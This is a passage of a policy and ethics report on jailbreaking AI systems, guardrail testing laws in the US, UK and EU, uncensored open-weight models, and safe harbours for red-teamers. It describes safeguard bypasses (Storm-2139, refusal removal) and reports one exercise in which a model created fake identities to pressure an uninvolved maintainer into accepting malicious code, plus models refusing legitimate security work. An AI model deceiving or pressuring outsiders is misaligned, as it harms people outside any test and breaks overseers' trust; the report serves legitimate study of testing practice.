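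That reasoning seems sound, and it means the refusal left researchers' legal position unchanged and was not a finding that jailbreaks infringe copyright law. The current exemptions run until 2027, when the Librarian is due to decide on a new set.

### The UK's promised defence

Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to computer material is unauthorised if a person isn't entitled to control access to the data and has no consent from somebody who is. The access of the bank's own red team is therefore authorised if somebody entitled to control it has agreed. An outsider without consent has no special defence for research in good faith.

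The government has promised such a defence since December 2025, but early plans were very narrow. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* (2026) reported in May, citing people briefed on the proposals, that the defence would cover only scanning systems connected to the internet. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people held it, or 0.4% of those working in the sector. They would have to do the tests personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

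These conditions would be a poor fit for AI testing. A conversation with a chatbot is hardly a scan, and the proposals didn't address whether tests run by an AI agent count as the person's own. The duty to stop would also be a problem, because a tester usually has to repeat an attack to find out whether a leaked secret is real.

On 9 December 2026, the government included the reform in its National Cyber Action Plan. According to the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026), the legal defence will let cybersecurity companies test organisations' security without fear of prosecution. KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't set out who would qualify and that the government hasn't yet published the bill. The final defence may be broader than the version described in May, but the 1990 rules apply for now.

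### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A bank that only rents such a model doesn't have this duty. The requirement took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

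The duty also gives outsiders no right to test. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter commit to giving some independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for their tests or publications if the evaluators protect user data and follow the company's disclosure procedure. This is closer to what jailbreak researchers have asked for than anything in US or UK law, though the company still has a large say in which evaluators get access.

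### When the test itself can break the law

Child sexual abuse imagery is the hardest case, because a successful test can produce material that is illegal to make or possess. A company can't authorise a crime, so the owner's consent doesn't protect the tester, and neither does running the model on the tester's own computer. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that, at the time, UK testers checking that a product couldn't create such images risked committing an offence if they inadvertently created one.

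Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating a defence for government-authorised testers who check whether a technology can produce illegal material or was made to do so. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime punishable by a fine to break them, charge fees, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. In its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), the government named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

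The power covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults who haven't consented, as well as images of children, according to a letter from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025). The offences listed in the act include possessing written advice on abusing children, so the defence could matter for models that produce only text. Because the list doesn't include offences under the Computer Misuse Act, an authorised tester would still need the system owner's consent.

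The act became law on 29 April 2026. Section 111, which lets ministers create a defence through regulations, came into force on 29 June. Ministers don't appear to have made the regulations, and until they do, nobody can rely on section 111 in court.

The same act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the act takes effect, but in August the official text still marked this offence as not in force. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence targets people who optimise models to produce such material, rather than AI developers in general. An uncensored language model therefore shouldn't count as a generator just because somebody removed its refusals, though no court has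 yet interpreted the wording.

The US has no federal equivalent. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws on possession, but these exemptions don't protect anyone from the stricter federal laws. Staff at Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child abuse, told Mithani that they would do more red-teaming if they knew which parts were legally risky.

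Indirect tests can fill some of the gap. Thorn reasons that a model able to depict both children and adult nudity should be presumed able to combine them, so testers can judge the risk without creating anything illegal. A developer might then try to remove one of the two from the training data. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in preliminary experiments her team removed about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, and the model could still produce harmless combinations that included it, such as a child wearing glasses. A developer that has filtered its data therefore can't assume the problem is solved, and in the US it can't safely check by testing directly.

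Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, recommends a narrow safe harbour passed by Congress. A public letter from the Justice Department would be quicker but easier to revoke. To stop offenders from posing as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. This limit seems reasonable for this kind of material, although it would leave out independent researchers, who may have the least reason to be lenient with a product. The UK's system of individual authorisations addresses the same risk and could in principle admit some outsiders.

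According to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on such a safe harbour in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of people without their consent. Congress doesn't seem to have passed one since. On 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with publishing intimate images without consent. The tracker covers only selected topics, so it may omit a safe harbour law.

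### Safe harbours for other kinds of testing

For most jailbreaks, researchers fear a lawsuit or a closed account more than a prison sentence. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in 2024. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, describes it as a voluntary commitment by companies to protect clearly defined good-faith research. Longpre says in the talk that researchers worry about losing their accounts, which has happened at several companies, and perhaps about their chances of working there later.

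The proposal has a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules and avoid harming anyone. The technical part protects their accounts. A university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to anyone it has banned. The technical part may matter more in practice, because a company can close an account in seconds and rarely has to explain why, whereas a lawsuit takes time and money and can make the company look bad.

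A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation and that company policies often discouraged it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, another proposal by Longpre and colleagues (2025), recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a coordination centre that would pass reports on to every company affected. The centre is needed because attacks written for one developer's model often worked on another's in the contests. A researcher who reports such an attack to only one company leaves the others exposed, but reporting it to each company separately means following a different set of rules each time. A shared collection of working jailbreaks would also be valuable to criminals, so the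 centre would need very good security.

In January, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that organisations can adopt to authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and promise to protect the people who do it. HackerOne already had a similar statement for conventional security research. According to CyberScoop, the new one extends to AI safety and other work on unintended behaviour, which older definitions of good-faith research cover poorly.

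If the bank adopted HackerOne's text, it would give up its own right to sue a tester, but the text wouldn't bind the developer of its model, its customers or a prosecutor. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, partly addresses this in its bounty programme rules. If a report affects another company, GitHub passes on the technical substance only after that company has promised not to take legal action against the researcher. GitHub shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

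### What developers permit

GitHub also promises not to sue or notify the police over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules. IBM (2025) protects good-faith security research too, but only if it concerns a security flaw or vulnerability, avoids harm to individuals, the public and IBM, and serves mainly to make the type of system studied safer. Research on a leaked customer record would clearly qualify, but research on a biased or dangerous answer might not.

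The leading AI developers forbid jailbreaking without their permission. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaks and prompt injections meant to produce harmful output unless the company has authorised them beforehand. Both companies invite testers through bounty programmes and private agreements, so researchers can seek permission. Read literally, though, these terms would cover much ordinary academic work on jailbreaks, and each company decides whether to tolerate it.

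Even a bounty programme may not cover the flaw a tester wants to report. Google's bounty for AI products, which started in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product leak private data or take actions the user didn't want. It doesn't pay for getting a model to write something harmful, which Google asks people to report through the product itself. This division makes some sense, because a bounty team can verify a leak and fix it like other security bugs, while a harmful answer usually requires more training or a better filter. But a tester who submits a jailbreak without checking the programme's scope may get neither a reward nor protection.

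### Vetted access

Vetted access reduces the need to get round guardrails. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anybody can use it. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. An approved security company can therefore ask Mythos for help with an exploit that Fable would refuse to write, instead of trying to jailbreak Fable.

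The approval changes what the model will do for its users, but not whom they may attack. A company with access to Mythos still needs the bank's consent before testing the bank's assistant. It would also have to check whether its agreement with Anthropic lets it study the guardrails. If so, the pair would make an unusually good baseline comparison.

A drawback of access programmes is that the developer decides who gets in. Longpre's talk criticises research access in general for this, because some groups of researchers end up underrepresented when explicit permission comes only through companies' selective programmes. A developer could also favour testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Some selection is hard to avoid for dangerous capabilities, but an independent body could do the vetting, as Longpre and colleagues suggested for accounts.

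### Microsoft's case against resellers

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is an example of clearly harmful use. In a complaint filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, Microsoft alleged that the group used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, built software that got past the safeguards, and resold the access along with instructions for producing harmful images. Microsoft says customers used it to create, among other things, intimate images of celebrities without their consent. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

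None of the safe harbours discussed here would protect the group's conduct, though some of its techniques may have resembled those of a red team. According to Microsoft, the access was unauthorised, the group sold the bypass instead of reporting it, and the images harmed real people.

The case may still not settle how the law treats jailbreaks. Microsoft's claims rely on both the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the copyright act, so a judge could in theory rule on whether bypassing an AI system's safeguards is illegal in itself. But using stolen credentials is unauthorised access on almost any reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a court could decide for Microsoft on that ground alone.

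## The ethical arguments over uncensored models and guardrail testing

Few people would defend what Microsoft accuses Storm-2139 of doing. Most uses of uncensored models are less clear-cut, and running one at home is usually legal. Whether anyone should make, publish or sell them is therefore mostly an ethical question, and the answer may differ for each. The bank's red team may have good reason to use an uncensored model in an isolated test environment, but that doesn't justify putting it on a public website.

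### Equal tools for defenders

Attackers ignore usage policies, so defenders who obey them may have to work with worse tools. Hugging Face's investigators had this problem in July, when commercial models blocked their analysis of the attack. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a less urgent case in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. Fable's safeguards also flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws.

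The usual reply is that vetted access solves this problem. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers would have got the model on the same day.

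But the head start was short. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Fasano and colleagues found can also build complete exploits by itself. AISI had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude models released four to seven months earlier. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because defenders can fix many flaws in four months, but the case for equal tools does get stronger each time an open-weight model catches up.

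Even then, defenders may not need a model without refusals, as Hugging Face's case showed. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but if they are right, a professional red team could do the same. Removing the refusals permanently would save the team some effort but would make a bigger difference to people who lack the team's skills.

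### Testing on behalf of people who can't

A customer can't test a bank's assistant and may learn about a weakness only when it leaks their balance, so someone else has to look for it first. Uncensored models have helped outsiders do this. Souly and colleagues used one to show that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and Franco used two to attack Anthropic's models. Developers rarely share their helpful-only versions. Without uncensored models, the public would have to rely more on what developers report about their own products.

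Critics can reply that researchers could remove the refusals from an open-weight model themselves and keep the modified model private. This is a good reply, but private copies make studies harder to repeat. Two modified versions of the same Qwen model behaved differently in Sokhansanj's tests, so another team's copy might give different results. Researchers could solve most of this problem by sharing copies with each other on request.

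Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attacker models succeed more often. Testers therefore want the most capable uncensored model available, but that model would also do the most damage if misused. The need for good tests is a reason to give testers access to it, but the case for publishing a model weakens as its capability increases.

### Hartford's case for models that answer

Eric Hartford, who makes the Dolphin family of uncensored models, published a well-known defence of them, *Uncensored Models*, in 2023. He compares a model on one's own computer to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which do what their owner wants, and sees no reason why a model should argue. *Uncensored AI Models*, a post by algiegray, lists the other arguments: American popular culture isn't universal, refusals get in the way of fiction and role-play, and curiosity is legitimate. The post also quotes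 Hartford's view that users are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are for what they do with a knife.

The ownership argument is fairly convincing for private use. An adult who writes a violent novel at home harms nobody and may reasonably object to a lecture. But owning a computer doesn't give anyone a right to hand a model to millions of strangers. The comparison with a knife also leaves out what the model might teach its user. If an answer gives someone an ability they didn't have, the risk falls on other people, who never agreed to it.

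Holding users responsible works only if somebody can identify them. NPR points out that people run these models offline on their own computers, so the developers can't see what they ask. A fine or a prison sentence also comes too late to prevent the harm to the victim.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool that automates the removal of refusals, makes a more political version of Hartford's cultural argument. He objects that a few companies decide what is acceptable, and told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". The concern is reasonable, and giving the public more say over guardrails would address part of it. But it applies much better to refusals about politics or sex than to refusals about explosives, because people in most cultures don't want their neighbours to get help with a bomb.

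Hartford's composability argument is the most relevant to testing. To build a model with their own rules, developers need one that follows instructions but has no built-in rules to conflict with theirs. Large companies use helpful-only models internally for this purpose, but small developers don't have them. This is a good reason for such models to exist, though again not necessarily for everyone to have them.

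Hartford also asked GPT-4 to write a rebuttal. In *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford grants that "both sides have validity" but calls the original argument stronger and "of course, correct".

### Copies that nobody can recall

If an attacker finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can add a filter, but can't do so for a model file on somebody else's computer. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original on average, which run more easily on ordinary computers.

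Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a hosting site could slow the spread considerably by acting against a few accounts, though it couldn't undo the spread that had already happened. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says its models persist as copies elsewhere but doesn't count them. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 33% of the uncensored models it identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

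People who publish uncensored models can reply that another copy hardly matters when equally capable ones are already available, and that somebody else would have published it anyway. One person's restraint probably changes little, since production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025.

The reply is weaker for the first uncensored version of a much more capable model, because nothing like it is available yet. The reply also shifts much of the responsibility to the original developer. A company that publishes weights can be almost certain that somebody will remove the refusals, so it should judge the release as if it were publishing the uncensored version. OpenAI did roughly this before it released gpt-oss.

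Permanence also benefits science, because researchers can repeat an experiment on a downloaded model years later. A hosted model can suddenly become unavailable, as Claude Fable 5 briefly did.

### What people build with uncensored models

Both sides accept that uncensored models are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Societies treat knives and explosives very differently even though both are dual-use, so how people actually use the models matters more than the label.

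10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The researchers rated the intent of 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing guardrails. They rated the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

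The 16% and the 25% describe the same set of applications, so they don't show that criminals outnumbered defenders. Some of the 257 cybersecurity tools may also be malicious, though at least 154 of the malicious applications must be other kinds of program. There was no category for harmless applications, so the 75% classed as ambiguous isn't a count of suspicious programs. A program that summarises contracts would be included if its author had chosen an uncensored model.

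GPT-5 did the sorting in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand. Suppose it correctly flags a share *c* of the malicious applications and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If it reports a malicious share *m*, the true share is

(*m* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

With *m* = 25%, *c* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the true share is about 19%. If the model is more cautious, with *c* = 70% and *f* = 2%, the true share is about 34%. 10a Labs didn't measure either error rate, so both figures are possible. A language model also has to judge mostly from what authors write about their programs, so it can miss a criminal's tool that is described as educational or flag a teenager's harmless chatbot that is described as a black-hat hacker.

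Counting applications doesn't show how many people use them. The applications had just over 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, or about seven each. A group of 109 applications built on one producer's models had 4,264 of those stars. The survey also leaves out private programs, which probably include those of most professional red teams and serious criminals.

Hartford's Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, or 30%. One GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a Dolphin model. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin for research that made jailbreak tests more accurate. The dual-use argument is right about these models, but the count of applications doesn't show whether Dolphin has done more good than harm.

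Lin and colleagues give more direct evidence of criminal use. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. The researchers also found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub applications that used such models.

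Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by using software to trace how models and datasets descend from one another. They checked 84 at random and all were uncensored, which is good evidence that the software rarely mislabels a model. But their definition includes models that never had guardrails. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general starting point for developers and has over 19 million downloads, most of which probably had nothing to do with crime. Lin and colleagues also list erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity. Some of the content involved children, which is a serious crime, but erotic role-play between an adult and a chatbot usually isn't illegal.

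Another way to test the argument is to look for damage after a capable model comes out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls writing that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Researchers then disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, in what became "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by the earlier view but was nervous about it.

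The disclosures don't show that attackers had used GLM-5.3, let alone an uncensored copy. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. A few quiet weeks are some evidence against immediate catastrophe, but we can infer little from them about slower harm or the next model.

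### The case of Abliteration.ai

Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells access to open-weight models after removing their refusals. At the end of August 2026, it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, soon after Z.ai released the original. The company advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, co-founder Devon argues that defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do. The company adds in *Developer-Controlled Security AI* that refusals interrupt automated tests and that changes to a provider's moderation can alter the results. Testers need an attacking model that stays the same throughout a study. But Abliteration.ai could also change its models, so a model stored on the tester's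 own computer would be more dependable.

The company says its editing removes the refusals and leaves the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. Fafuła's experiment with share prices is a reason to check this claim before using such a model as a baseline. By the company's own figures, a model it has edited still refuses 3 of 100 harmful requests.

Customers can add a moderation layer called Policy Gateway. According to the company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the customer writes the rules and the software allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. This could help the bank stop its own staff from misusing the model, but it doesn't protect the public from a criminal customer, who can leave it off. In one example on the page, the software allows a request for exploit code because it matches a policy for "authorized" security work, but the policy's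 name doesn't prove that the target's owner has agreed.

In September, SC Media reported that Abliteration.ai hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks. The company argues that such checks are poor at distinguishing legitimate use from abuse. It has a point, since a passport doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. But people may behave differently if they can be traced, and an investigator could at least find out who had the account.

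The company also doesn't store prompts or answers by default. Security teams have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain a client's passwords. But with weak identity checks as well, nobody may be able to reconstruct what an abusive customer did. The company could keep one of these policies and still be accountable, but keeping both is hard to justify.

Besides the missing checks, critics object to the risk of misuse and the lack of regulation. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens uncensored models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen told readers on X to expect a grey market in models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is alarmed that US companies can sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

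A test by TechCrunch supports them. Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that the model agreed to write code to steal browser passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The test shows that the model did not refuse these requests, but an expert would have to check whether its answers were useful. In late October, the company added a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders", which also made the service cheaper for anyone else.

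An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. So even Abliteration.ai accepts that a provider should refuse some requests whatever the customer's rules say. Requests for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen seem to belong in the same category, since very few red teams need those instructions to test a chatbot.

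Security firms disagree about the service. SC Media reports that some find such tools valuable for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather fine-tune existing models themselves.

### Hosted, published or private

A tester who needs an uncensored model can rent one, download one or use one that never leaves the laboratory. These options differ in whether someone can later withdraw access to the model and whether anyone is accountable for misuse.

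| Arrangement | Who can withdraw the model | Who can notice misuse | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The provider | The provider, if it monitors use and knows its customers | The model's replies |
| Open release | Nobody, once others have copies | Usually nobody | The whole model, for as long as copies exist |
| Private use in a laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory's staff | Whatever the laboratory shares |

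Hosted access seems a sensible compromise if the provider keeps records and checks customers' identities, which Abliteration.ai largely does not do. The provider can still close an account or withdraw a model, but if the underlying weights are public, a determined customer can make or download another uncensored copy.

Private use is the easiest to reverse, because the laboratory can delete the model, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began with private models, so keeping a model in a laboratory protects the public only if the isolation works.

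Some disadvantages of open release depend on timing. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cybersecurity tests but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners evaluated its safety. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Two weeks is short compared with the months that Mythos Preview's users had, but a delay still lets a developer change its mind about a release it couldn't later reverse.

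Private use should probably be the default for guardrail tests. A hosted service with proper records would suit teams that can't run a large model themselves. Open release is easiest to defend for models that are useful as baselines but add little to what attackers already have.

### People who never agreed to take part

The bank's red team and managers have agreed to a test, but its customers haven't. Using planted secrets and invented customer records keeps most of the risk away from real customers. If testers still expose a real person's record, the bank should tell that person whenever they could do something about it, such as change a password, even if the law doesn't require it.

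A test can also involve strangers directly. On 23 October, Anthropic published more details of what Claude Mythos 5 had done during a cybersecurity exercise earlier in the year. Wright reports that the model found a real software project on GitHub, tried to insert malicious code and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no part in the exercise, into accepting it. To cover this kind of harm, a test's scope should specify whether the model may contact anyone, as well as listing computers and data.

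### People who read the answers

Red-teamers may spend their days reading about torture, suicide or child abuse. Content moderators do similar work, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators that the work had damaged their mental health. Red-teamers also have to write harmful requests, which can mean imitating an abuser for hours.

Uncensored models may be worse for testers to work with than guarded ones because some encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that it was "jarring" to see a model cheerfully praise the idea of building a bomb. Hunter worried mainly about lonely users, but testers see the same kind of reply.

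Employers should tell applicants what they would have to read, let workers refuse a subject without penalty, and pay for counselling. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly recommend that red-teamers be able to step away from disturbing work and get support for their mental health.

Automated judges can reduce how much people have to read, but they make too many mistakes to replace people entirely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses thousands of replies labelled by people. A random sample of 400 is enough to estimate a judge's overall error rate with a margin of error of at most about five percentage points, so a team that needs only this figure can spare its members thousands of disturbing replies. Measuring rare errors requires more labels.

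### What testers should publish

Publishing a weakness helps users, other developers and researchers, but it also helps attackers until the weakness is fixed. Testers of a hosted model should therefore wait until it is fixed before publishing. Even then, a report can often describe the kind of attack and its success rate without including the text that worked.

Waiting to publish an attack helps less with an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. An attacker can also remove the model's refusals, so publishing a jailbreak for it adds little. The larger danger is that the attack may work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues lowered this risk by publishing attacks that had failed against every closed model in their contest, though new models could still be vulnerable to them.

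Surveys of misuse raise a similar problem. Lin and colleagues planned to release their list of uncensored models, the software for finding them, a set of test questions and answers written by such models, and a catalogue of applications. Hosting sites could use the list to enforce their rules, and other researchers could use it to check the findings, but criminals could also use it to find models. Giving the full list to hosting sites and researchers while publishing only the totals would keep most of the benefit, though outsiders would have to trust them.

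Researchers should also be fair to the people they write about. 10a Labs named the accounts that repackage the most uncensored models, but it used only public information and didn't try to identify the owners. One of these accounts converts models of every kind, and 10a Labs reports that only 6% of its output is uncensored. Without that percentage, readers could mistake a general conversion service for a campaign against guardrails.

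### The Menlo Report's four principles

The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 as an ethical guide for research on computers and networks. It took three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, the basis of US rules for research on human subjects, and added a fourth.

Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves and to protect those who can't. It also applies to people whom the research affects indirectly. The bank's testers can give informed consent and withdraw it later, but its customers usually can't consent to a test they don't know about, so the test should use invented customers.

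Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the likely benefits against the risks. The red team should therefore use the least dangerous model that is adequate for its test. Basileak would be enough to check whether the leak detector works. A team that needs a strong attacker may have to use an uncensored frontier model, but it should first check that the model is isolated and plan how to limit the damage if something escapes.

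Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. A company shouldn't assign the most disturbing material to its lowest-paid contractors. It should also test in the languages its customers speak, because Serpa and colleagues found that many leaks involved a language other than English. Publishing uncensored models also raises a problem of justice, because hobbyists and researchers get most of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk.

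The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, includes obeying the law and being open and accountable about methods and results. A red team can satisfy it by recording who approved a test, what went wrong and what the system's owner fixed. Someone who uploads an uncensored model anonymously and never answers questions would struggle to meet it.

These principles work well for the bank's test, where a review board could estimate the risks and ask for changes. They are less decisive about publishing an uncensored model, because beneficence depends on how people will use it, and nobody can observe most of that use. Two reviewers could both apply the Menlo Report carefully and still disagree because they expect different amounts of misuse.

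### Where the two sides still part

Critics and supporters of uncensored models agree more than their slogans suggest. Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities can also help defenders. Abliteration.ai refuses some requests, and Hartford's argument about ownership does not justify attacking another person's computer. Both sides could accept a test in which the system's owner has agreed, the model runs in isolation, the secrets are fake and the tester reports any flaws.

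The critics disagree with Weidmann and Hartford about whether people should be able to get a capable uncensored model anonymously. The critics think the makers should have to show that a release is safe, because it can't be undone. Weidmann and Hartford think the people who want to restrict a release should have to justify that, because restrictions give a few companies power over what everyone else may ask.

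Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. Investigators could record which model an attacker used and whether it was uncensored, and security teams could report which flaws they found only with an uncensored model. But Weidmann objects to having gatekeepers at all, so evidence of misuse might not change that view, and neither would a fairer way of vetting users.
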